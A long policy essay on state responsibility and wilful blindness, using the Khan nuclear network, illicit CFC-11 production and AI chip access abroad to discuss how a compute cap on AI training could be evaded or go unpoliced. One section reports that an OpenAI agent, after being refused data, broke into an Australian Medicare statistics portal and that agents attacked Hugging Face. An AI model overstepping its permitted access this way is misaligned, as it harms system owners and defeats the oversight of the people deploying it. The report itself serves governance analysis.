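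The network also used a Malaysian factory called Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff. A report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes how Tahir ordered what he said were oil and gas components. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, of a grade not subject to export controls, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent 14 types of component to Dubai.

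Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, supervised the work. He took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a component and told them he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the components had difficulty telling whether the parts were for a centrifuge, because other industries could use similar ones.

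The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. This is plausible, but the police report relies heavily on Tahir's own account, and CBS News reported that the son of Malaysia's prime minister controlled the company.

### Seizure, confession and pardon

In March 2003 Libya opened secret talks with Britain, and later the United States, about giving up its weapons programmes. It was reluctant to reveal everything until October, when Italian authorities searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in the port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts, packed in boxes with SCOPE's logo, but missed a consignment from Turkey, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya. The seizure showed the Libyans that foreign intelligence agencies knew about their suppliers, and in December Libya agreed to dismantle the programmes.

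The head of the CIA, George Tenet, showed Musharraf evidence against Khan in September 2003. Pakistani investigators questioned at least 26 people over the following months. They also intercepted letters in which Khan advised the Iranians to blame people who had died. When Khan met Musharraf on 1 February 2004, he likewise blamed two dead aides of the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto.

Three days later Khan confessed on television, in English. He took full responsibility and denied that the government had ever approved what he did, according to the text that the Federation of American Scientists published. Musharraf announced a pardon the next day, as PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) reported. The government kept Khan under house arrest and did not publish his signed 12-page confession.

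But Khan had told investigators that several army chiefs knew about his sales. In 2008 he withdrew his televised confession, saying he had made it under pressure. He also told the Associated Press that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuges for North Korea in 2000, and that Musharraf must have consented. Musharraf's spokesman called this a lie. Khan had an interest in both versions, since the confession won him a pardon and the retraction might restore his reputation.

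### What did the government know?

Most of the evidence that Pakistan's leaders knew about Khan's sales is circumstantial, and much of it has another possible explanation.

| Evidence | Why it suggests that leaders knew | Why they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory brochure at a Karachi trade fair in 2000 | A state laboratory was openly offering all the components of an enrichment plant | The brochure shows what the laboratory offered, not who approved the offer |
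| A government notice about nuclear exports in 2000 | Officials expected such exports and were prepared to allow them | The notice told exporters how to apply for permission, so it may have been an attempt at control |
| Military aircraft | Air force C-130s, or planes from connected charter firms, probably carried centrifuge equipment to North Korea | The aircraft were already carrying missiles and other arms, which could have hidden Khan's cargo |
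| Army officers guarding the laboratory | The army selected them | They reported to Khan, and their job was to keep foreign spies out |
| Khan's wealth | Investigators had recorded $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu by 2000 | The money suggests that he was trading for himself, and officials may have put it down to ordinary corruption |

The notice is the hardest item to interpret, because a government might introduce licences for a trade it approves of or for one it has lost control of. But the Brown Political Review, a student magazine, treats the notice as proof that the government was involved on some level.

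Musharraf's memoir contains more direct evidence that Pakistan knew. He wrote that in early 1999, when he was army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts had received secret briefings at Khan's laboratory while posing as missile engineers. He summoned Khan but took no further action after Khan denied it. Pakistan therefore had a specific warning two years before Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory.

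Officials had received earlier warnings about Khan. In 1989 the head of Inter-Services Intelligence, Pakistan's main intelligence agency, reported that Khan was meeting suspicious people in Dubai. The president advised Khan to be careful and to avoid the agency. He may have approved of the sales, or only wanted to protect Khan's secret purchases for Pakistan. Scientists at a rival state organisation also complained about Khan several times, but officials attributed the complaints to jealousy. In 1996 the army chief ordered an audit of Khan's laboratory, but the political leadership soon dropped it.

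Some leaders may have supported Khan's sales to Iran. Benazir Bhutto said that military officials and scientists asked her between 1988 and 1990 to allow exports of nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*. She said she had a policy against it. Two American officials said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, then army chief, threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if the United States cut off arms sales. Beg denied authorising any transfer, and the IISS dossier found no evidence that anyone clearly ordered Khan to supply Iran.

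The case that Pakistan's government was involved is strongest for the transfers to North Korea. The army would have taken part in any decision to buy North Korean missiles, and Pakistan was so short of foreign currency in 1996 that it may have wanted to pay with centrifuges. Pakistan said it had paid $210 million in cash. The IISS dossier describes that price as affordable, but notes that there is little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan. He would presumably have been paid if he had sold the centrifuges for personal profit.

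Libya is the weakest example of state involvement. Pakistan had little to gain from the deal, most deliveries took place after Khan had left the laboratory, and many of the parts came from factories outside Pakistan. By then Pakistan was also working closely with the United States, which would have made an official sale to Libya extremely risky. Khan's offer to sell a bomb design to Iraq in 1990 also looks private, since the government had no obvious reason to arm both Iraq and Iran, which had recently fought an eight-year war.

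Christopher Clary argued in a 2005 thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School that Khan was largely acting on his own. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Clary found no proof that the state knew about the transfers and thought their dangers to Pakistan outweighed the benefits. But the IISS dossier says that Pakistan's government should have known what Khan was doing, and describes him as partly a government representative and partly an independent businessman, with the balance varying by deal. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, suggests that the country's leaders may have chosen not to ask.

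The dossier's conclusion fits the evidence better, because complete ignorance is hard to reconcile with the warnings of 1989 and 1999. But those warnings do not show that the government ordered any particular sale.

### What Pakistan gave up and what it kept

Pakistan had to remove its most famous scientist, humiliate him in public and help to dismantle his network. It put questions to Khan for the IAEA, the United States and several other governments, and passed on his answers. After first refusing, it sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA in Vienna so that inspectors could compare the uranium traces on them with those found in Iran.

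Pakistan would not let foreigners interview Khan, saying he might reveal national secrets. It also rejected an international investigation and inspections of its nuclear sites. On 2 May 2006, a few days after releasing the last of Khan's detained colleagues, it declared the matter closed, although the IAEA still had questions.

The American government accepted most of this. In March 2003, almost a year before the confession, the State Department had told Congress by letter that the facts about possible transfers to North Korea did not justify sanctions. When reporters asked about Khan's pardon, a department spokesman said it was not for the United States to judge. Six weeks after the confession, the United States announced that it would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", which gave Pakistan easier access to military assistance. In 2005 the United States was also providing Pakistan with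 a five-year aid package worth $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*.

The United States avoided punishing Pakistan mainly because of the war against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. It depended on Pakistan for intelligence and for access to Afghanistan, and feared that Islamists might take power if Musharraf fell. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States had made a similar choice in the 1980s, when it gave Pakistan about $600 million a year despite the country's bomb programme because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. American officials also wanted Khan's information quickly, and were more likely to get it by cooperating with Musharraf than by punishing him.

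Musharraf's denial made this policy easier to defend. If he had admitted that the state sold the centrifuges, the American president would have found it harder to avoid imposing sanctions or formally waiving them. But the denial did not protect Pakistan completely. In 2006 the United States agreed to cooperate with India on civil nuclear power but refused Pakistan a similar deal because of Khan's sales.

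Some of Khan's foreign partners received harsher treatment than he did, but few spent long in prison.

| Person or company | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest |
| Khan's colleagues in Pakistan | Helped with transfers | Some spent months in detention, but no prosecution is known |
| Buhary Syed Abu Tahir | Main intermediary in Dubai | Spent four years in detention in Malaysia without trial |
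| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer who worked on the Libyan order | Received a sentence of five and a half years in 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Arranged the South African pipework | Received suspended sentences |
| SCOPE | Made components in Malaysia | Police cleared its managers |
| Mitutoyo, a Japanese company | Sold precision measuring machines | The company and five executives pleaded guilty |

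Agence France-Presse reported in 2007 that only a few of the 40 people whom investigators had linked to Khan were in prison. Prosecutors often struggled to use secret intelligence in court or to prove what a supplier had known. Many exports had also been lawful. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, explained in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) that traders often exploited loopholes in export controls without doing anything explicitly illegal.

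### A state organ, but no broken treaty

Pakistan could have been responsible for Khan's conduct under the ILC Articles even if its leaders knew nothing about it. Khan ran a state laboratory, and a state is responsible for what its officials do in that capacity, even when they act against orders.

Pakistan could have argued that Khan was trading privately for money, but he sold the laboratory's own centrifuges and used his official access to ship them, much as the officers in the *Caire* case used their status and their barracks. The argument is stronger for the period after March 2001, when Khan left the laboratory and ran the Libyan order from Dubai. He still held the title of government adviser, but his duties in that role were unlikely to include making parts in Malaysia for Libya.

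Attributing the sales to Pakistan would not have been enough to make it legally responsible, because a state must also have breached an international obligation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its recognised nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but Pakistan never joined it. Pakistan would not have broken the treaty even if its president had signed an order to sell centrifuges to Libya.

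Iran and Libya had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were violating it, so other states might have accused Pakistan of helping them do so. Article 16 of the ILC Articles makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another to commit a wrongful act. But it applies only if the act would also be wrongful for the state that helps, and the treaty did not bind Pakistan. A state that had not accepted a compute cap could use the same defence if it supplied chips to a country that had.

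Malaysia's position was almost the reverse, because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but SCOPE was a private company. Under the treaty's export rule, each state only "undertakes not to provide" certain nuclear equipment, so Malaysia could reply that the state itself had provided nothing. It also had no comprehensive law on sensitive exports until 2010.

### Security Council Resolution 1540

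A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush called for a United Nations resolution requiring states to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding decisions to protect international peace, so the resolution applies to every UN member state, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

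Its main obligations concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. Each state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use such weapons
- adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using them, or from helping or financing others to do so
- keep account of related materials, protect them physically, and control their movement across borders, including exports, transit and brokering

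The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the relevant activity. The head of a government laboratory who sold centrifuges without permission would meet that definition. If the resolution had been in force during Khan's sales, Pakistan could have blamed him for acting alone, but it would have had to show that it had laws and controls against what he did. In 2004 its officials found they had no export-control law under which to charge him. Its existing export regulations also exempted defence ministry agencies, according to the Arms Control Association.

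Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. A state that passes no law against private weapons trafficking is in breach even if nobody there has tried it, but a state with good laws and active inspectors is not automatically in breach when a smuggler gets past them. Cases in between depend largely on what counts as "appropriate" and "effective", which the resolution uses repeatedly but does not define.

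States have done fairly well at reporting and less well at enforcement. By the early 2020s, more than 180 of the 193 members of the United Nations had reported on their measures at least once to the Security Council's 1540 committee. But in 2016 the Council said that enforcement, the financing of weapons programmes, the security of materials, and controls on exports and transit needed more attention. The committee relies mainly on what governments tell it. It cannot inspect a factory or fine a state, and it prefers helping governments draft laws to accusing them of breaking the rules. Its mandate runs until November 2032.

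Pakistan passed an export-control law in September 2004 that allowed prison sentences of up to 14 years. The Congressional Research Service later credited Pakistan with stronger export laws and better checks on nuclear staff, but warned that political instability could undermine both. Malaysia's 2010 law also followed pressure to carry out the resolution. These changes suggest that a binding duty to legislate can close some gaps, though neither country has since faced a test as severe as the Khan network.

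### Khan's laboratory and a private AI company

A government might be as reluctant to investigate a leading AI company as Pakistan was to investigate Khan. Officials who expect the company to give their country a military or economic advantage may ignore complaints from its rivals or drop an awkward audit. They may also lack the expertise to judge what it buys. Khan ordered far more parts than Pakistan's centrifuges needed, and apparently nobody noticed. A developer could buy more chips than its declared work requires, or obtain them through intermediaries like those who already smuggle AI chips.

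Covert AI training by a private firm would raise a different legal problem. Khan was a state official, so it was relatively easy to attribute his sales to Pakistan, but Pakistan had not promised to refrain from such sales. A state that joined a compute cap would have promised to comply with it, but other states would find it much harder to attribute a private developer's training run to that state.

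Investigators of covert AI training might also find fewer traces of official help than in Khan's case. Khan obtained his first centrifuges, his suppliers and much of his expertise through Pakistan's state programme, although *The Khan network*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes his network as the first private enterprise to control everything needed for a nuclear weapons programme. A large AI company may already have its own engineers, chips and money, so it could exceed a cap on AI training without using government aircraft or equipment. Its government's claim of ignorance would be easier to believe than Pakistan's.

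Khan was also most vulnerable to exposure by his customers. Iran disclosed its foreign suppliers when it needed to explain the uranium particles, and Libya handed over documents and equipment in return for better relations with the West. A company that trains a model for its own use has no customer who could expose it. It could also exceed a low cap within a month, whereas Libya still had unopened boxes of centrifuge parts six years after it first approached Khan.

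## Can a government escape blame by not looking?

Pakistan's leaders received warnings about Khan and failed to follow them up. A more calculating government could arrange to receive few warnings. It might join a compute cap and pass the necessary law, but give its regulator so few staff or such narrow powers that the regulator would be unlikely to discover a forbidden training run. If another state found one, the government could truthfully say that it had not known.

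This strategy is a form of wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts that would establish one's knowledge. It is tempting because a government that knows about a violation has a duty to act. If an inspector finds an illegal cluster, the government has to shut it down, perhaps harming a company it regards as a national asset. Keeping the inspectorate weak avoids that decision and leaves little evidence, since nobody has to send the company a secret order or supply it with chips.

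A government could avoid learning about covert training by giving its regulator a small budget. It could also limit the regulator to reading documents that companies file, stop the customs service from sharing its records, or leave senior posts vacant for years.

### What the law expects a government to find out

Domestic courts have long dealt with people who avoid learning inconvenient facts. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to act deliberately to avoid confirming it. A courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it can therefore be as guilty as one who looked.

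International law has no settled rule for treating a government that deliberately avoids the facts as if it knew them. This matters most where a rule covers only what a state does knowingly, as Article 16 of the ILC Articles does for helping another state break the law. Many duties of prevention also cover what a state should have known. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia's duty to act began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Under that standard, an accuser has to prove only that a reasonably attentive government would have found the facts, not that officials avoided them on purpose.

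What a government should have found depends on the administration it ought to have. In 2001 the International Law Commission completed a separate set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. In its commentary, the Commission expects even poor states to have a minimum of vigilance, infrastructure and monitoring, which it calls "a natural attribute of any Government". These articles are not a treaty, and they concern physical harm, so they would apply to a compute cap only by analogy.

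A state that agreed to a cap and appointed no inspectors would probably fall below that minimum, and its ignorance would be a poor defence. It would be much harder to blame a state whose six inspectors visited some sites but missed the hidden one, even if the finance minister had deliberately chosen too few inspectors.

A government may also genuinely lack the means to act. In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda complained that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Zairean territory. The International Court of Justice rejected this part of the claim. The rebels operated in remote mountains where the central government had almost no presence, and the judges could not conclude that its inaction amounted to toleration. Judge Peter Tomka disagreed because he thought a government still had a duty of vigilance in parts of its territory where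 it was absent.

The majority's approach is fairer to a state that has lost control of a region, but it could also reward a government for staying away. Unlike a mountain hideout, a large data centre needs imported equipment and a grid connection, so it will usually be in a place where the state has working offices.

Intent is even harder to establish than capacity. Legislatures cut regulators' budgets because the state is in debt, because they distrust regulation or because they want the money for hospitals, and officials are unlikely to write down that they want a regulator to fail. An accuser can avoid this problem by arguing that the government's effort was inadequate whatever its motive, since due diligence does not generally require proof of bad faith. But judges may hesitate to tell a government how to spend its money, and other states still need to know the motive to decide whether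 to offer to train the regulator's staff or impose sanctions.

### The secret return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, so states agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments. They were supposed to end production for such uses by 2010, and had reported almost none since 2006.

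Old foam still leaks CFC-11, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the stock ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. The concentration of the gas in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The team calculated that emissions had averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or about a quarter.

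The scientists considered several innocent explanations. Changes in atmospheric circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase, according to their simulations. But circulation alone could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to release its gas twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Chemical plants can make CFC-11 by accident, but probably only in small amounts.

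The remaining explanation was unreported new production. After 2012, air with high levels of CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii also contained other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues did not name a country.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. One producer said local officials phoned him before city inspectors arrived so that he could close his factory. The group could not verify every account, but the New York Times had published similar ones a month earlier. A factory owner in Shandong province told the newspaper that nobody had come to check what he was using.

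Atmospheric scientists then traced much of the increase to eastern China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where passing plumes of pollution had contained more CFC-11 since 2012. They combined these with weather data to work out where the plumes had come from. Most of the rise came from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces, as the researchers explain in *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* (Dialogue Earth).

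Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was 40% to 60% of the estimated global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody established where the rest came from. The monitoring network had gaps, so other countries may have contributed without being noticed (The Conversation, 2019).

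China had already closed some illegal plants. After the 2018 reports, its environment ministry inspected more than a thousand foam companies. The ministry said it had found CFC-11 at ten of them and disputed that illegal use was widespread. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the head of an insulation company to prison for ten months for using the gas.

By then the extra emissions had disappeared. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) put eastern China's 2019 emissions at about 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, below the 2008–2012 average of about 7,200.

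### Why nobody held China responsible

Other states had a good legal argument against China. The Montreal Protocol requires each party to "ensure" that national production stays within its limit, and China's limit for CFC-11 was zero from 2010, apart from narrow exemptions. On an ordinary reading, a secret factory's output counts towards the national total whether or not officials know about it. China could have replied, using the reasoning of the 2011 seabed mining opinion, that "ensure" required only diligence.

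No tribunal had to choose between these readings, because no state appears to have brought a formal complaint. The Protocol's compliance committee relies mainly on the figures that governments report, and China's figures did not include the secret factories. The scientists had identified provinces rather than factories. They could not determine which industries were responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The treaty also lets one state take another to court only if both have agreed to this in advance.

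Governments also had a practical reason for restraint, since they needed China's help to find and close the factories. In November 2018, the parties to the Protocol urged every government to enforce the ban and did not single out China.

It remains unclear whether Chinese officials chose not to look. The rapid fall in emissions suggests that the government could have acted earlier, and it had already accepted $150 million from the Protocol's fund to close its CFC industry. If local officials did warn producers about inspections, their conduct would count as China's under Article 4 of the ILC Articles.

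But the ministry's ignorance may have been genuine. China has many small foam makers, and the ministry may not have known where to search until foreign scientists identified a region. Local governments in China have also often protected polluting employers from national rules.

A compute cap would be harder to enforce than the ban on CFC-11 in one respect. CFC-11 drifted to measuring stations abroad, and Chinese officials could not stop scientists there from detecting it. A training run emits no gas that foreign scientists could trace, so a government that chose not to look could stay ignorant for longer.

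### What governments can see of AI development in 2026

Governments get most of their knowledge of frontier training from the companies that do it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. It can also apply the stricter rules to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough, but only if it knows the model exists.

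In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In 2026 the White House considered stronger government review but settled on a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Government testers can learn a great deal about the models companies submit but may never hear about a model that a company keeps secret.

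The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has the most relevant experience of any American agency. It had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 financial year. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The bureau also controls exports of many other goods with military uses, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

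Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. At 2025 prices, that many H100s would have cost about $20 billion, roughly a hundred times the bureau's annual budget. The comparison is crude, because an agency doesn't need to spend as much as the smugglers do. But a bureau with one officer in a large region can check only a small fraction of the chips that arrive there, and Congress could choose to pay for more officers.

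Even a larger bureau could miss covert training in the United States, because its work concerns exports and it has no general power to inspect American training runs. Developers also no longer have to report their largest runs to the federal government.

### An intrusion that Australia learned of by email

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending in Australia. After a government institute refused it access to non-public data, the agent broke into an old statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to establish when people learned of the intrusion.

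| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |
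| 19 September | The news had reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing its models' past activity. It had begun that review after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The damage was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

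Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that the law left it to OpenAI to decide whether to tell the government. The company later began watching its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), an executive told a parliamentary committee in October that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. The delay in the Medicare case was therefore not technically necessary.

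This incident is only indirect evidence about covert training. OpenAI says the intrusion was unintended, and Australia was the victim rather than the government responsible for supervising the company. But the Australian government still waited 83 days even though OpenAI did eventually report the intrusion, and a company deliberately breaking a cap would not report itself at all.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that it plans a regulator that can impose large fines, and rules requiring developers to report serious incidents and let outside experts test their systems. But the review asked the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it created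 no new duty and set no start date. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge its explanation of why officials missed the intrusion.

Australian officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems. Under existing offences of this type, such as Britain's for failing to prevent bribery, a company can defend itself by showing that it took adequate precautions. Prosecutors don't have to prove what its managers knew, so the managers gain nothing by staying ignorant.

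The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The prime minister had described the intrusion in public, so the police had information about it even without a report. But according to the same article, the agent broke no existing law, which may better explain why the police did not investigate.

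### Voluntary tests and compulsory audits

American states have disagreed about whether to make developers hire outside auditors. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act and a later draft of California's S.B. 53 would have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. California's law instead makes developers disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois recently approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires audits. According to CSIS, the European Union's AI Act does not require them.

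A government can set up a voluntary testing scheme in weeks and change the tests whenever the models change, and a company may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine it. But the company decides what to submit, and if it stays silent, officials have no particular reason to suspect anything.

When reporting is compulsory, a missing report can be a warning. If every developer with more than 1,000 advanced chips must file an audit by 1 March and one does not, the regulator has a reason to investigate from 2 March. A government that ignored the missing audit would struggle to claim later that it had no grounds for suspicion. The same is true of compulsory incident reports, such as those New York's law requires within 72 hours.

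Audits also have limits. The state laws mainly cover safety plans and the risks of declared models, so an auditor checking whether a developer follows its published plan has no reason to look for a warehouse the plan doesn't mention. To help enforce a compute cap, auditors would need to compare the company's chip purchases and electricity bills with its declared training. It would also help if the regulator chose the auditors, since a company that picks its own can avoid the most inquisitive ones.

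### Signs that a government chose not to look

Outsiders can rarely prove why a regulator is weak, but they can compare what the government did with what it could have done.

| What to compare | Suggests real incapacity | Suggests choice |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and workload | Most of the country's regulators are short of money | The AI regulator is poor while the government subsidises AI companies |
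| Legal powers | A court has blocked inspections | Officials have the power to inspect and never use it |
| Tips | Staff record every tip and start with the most serious | Nobody follows up detailed tips about favoured companies |
| Offers of help | The government asks for equipment or training | It refuses free help and suggests no alternative |

Budgets are the easiest of these to measure. Suppose State A has 1,200 registered clusters and four inspectors, each of whom can visit 25 sites a year. They would reach each site once in twelve years, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s can exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. State A would need 48 inspectors to visit every site annually. At $200,000 each, they would cost $9.6 million a year, less than a third of the price of one such cluster.

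A country that hosts hundreds of these clusters could hardly say it cannot afford inspectors. It could also charge the owners a fee, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges nuclear plant operators. Annual visits would not reveal an unregistered site, but the regulator would at least have staff to send when it received a tip.

Officials may leave a power unused for a year only because nothing has happened, but failing to use it after a specific warning is much more suspicious. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, but its staff checked the inbox daily and confirmed the problem within days. That looks more like a slow procedure than wilful blindness. Pakistan's leaders, who dropped an audit of Khan's laboratory in 1996, are harder to excuse.

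Refusing help is harder to interpret, because a government may reasonably fear that foreign inspectors will steal military or commercial secrets. Its refusal is more suspicious if it also rejects ways of reducing that risk, such as inspectors from a neutral country.

Changes in a government's rules over time may reveal more than any single comparison. The United States dropped its reporting rule in 2025 as part of an open policy of deregulation, when it had no compute cap to enforce, so the decision is not evidence of evasion. If a government repealed such a rule soon after joining a cap, while its companies were buying more chips each year, other states could fairly ask whether it was trying to avoid learning about violations.

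## Who is responsible when training moves to another country?

A government may also be unaware of a training run because the chips are in another country. Companies already rent or build computing capacity abroad, where electricity may be cheaper or chips easier to obtain. Moving training abroad would not in itself violate a compute cap unless the parties had agreed to forbid it. But if a company exceeded the cap abroad, several governments could each argue that another should have stopped it.

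### How companies train abroad today

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips elsewhere. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

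In one of the largest known deals, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, puts the likely cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own the chips. It had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance was also considering a site in Indonesia. Nvidia said that American rules allowed such arrangements by design. Those rules mainly governed where companies shipped chips rather than who used them remotely, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* explains.

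ByteDance gained access to more Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through Spring, its subsidiary in Singapore. Spring was a customer of Nscale, a British cloud company, and accounted for 73% of its revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

American companies also build data centres abroad, including in the Persian Gulf, where they need export licences for the chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences for chips in the United Arab Emirates equivalent to about 82,000 Nvidia A100s, an older model. OpenAI and several partners are building a site in Abu Dhabi that they plan to expand to one gigawatt.

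The table converts the reported chip numbers into H100-equivalents and uses the same 40% utilisation as the earlier estimates.

| Project | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Malaysia (36,000 B200s, planned) | 82,000 | 9 hours |
| Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates (licensed by late 2025) | 26,000 | 27 hours |
| ByteDance in Indonesia (7,000 B200s, under consideration) | 16,000 | 44 hours |
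| ByteDance in Norway (2,000 B200s) | 4,500 | 6 days |

These times describe only what the hardware could do. Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia and Thailand to train models, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), but public reports rarely identify which models they trained where.

### Five governments and one training run

The Norwegian deal connected five countries. ByteDance is Chinese, Spring is Singaporean, Nscale is British, the chips are in Norway and an American company designed them. The engineers who use a foreign cluster can be in a third country, since ByteDance has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. If a company used such a cluster to exceed a cap that bound all these states, each government would have different powers and evidence.

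| State | Power to act | What it can see | What others could blame it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state of the developer | Can give orders to the parent company and punish its managers | Accounts, plans and headquarters staff | Failing to control its company abroad, if its duty extends that far |
| Host state | Can enter the site, cut the power and seize the chips | Imports, permits and electricity use | Failing to prevent a violation on its territory |
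| Cloud provider's state | Can make the provider check customers and cut them off | Contracts and payments | Failing to regulate the provider |
| Chip exporter's state | Can refuse licences and stop future supplies | Sales and licence applications | Approving chips for a run it knew was illegal |
| State where the staff work | Can search offices and prosecute people | Employment records and tips | Letting people run a forbidden project from its territory |

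The host state is usually best placed to stop a training run. In *Lotus* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Chinese or British police could not raid the Norwegian site unless Norway agreed.

But the host may know little about the customer. When Nscale filed for an American stock market listing, it did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document named only Spring as a significant customer. Host governments can ask for more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Once Malaysia has these figures, it will be harder for it to claim that it did not notice a large cluster.

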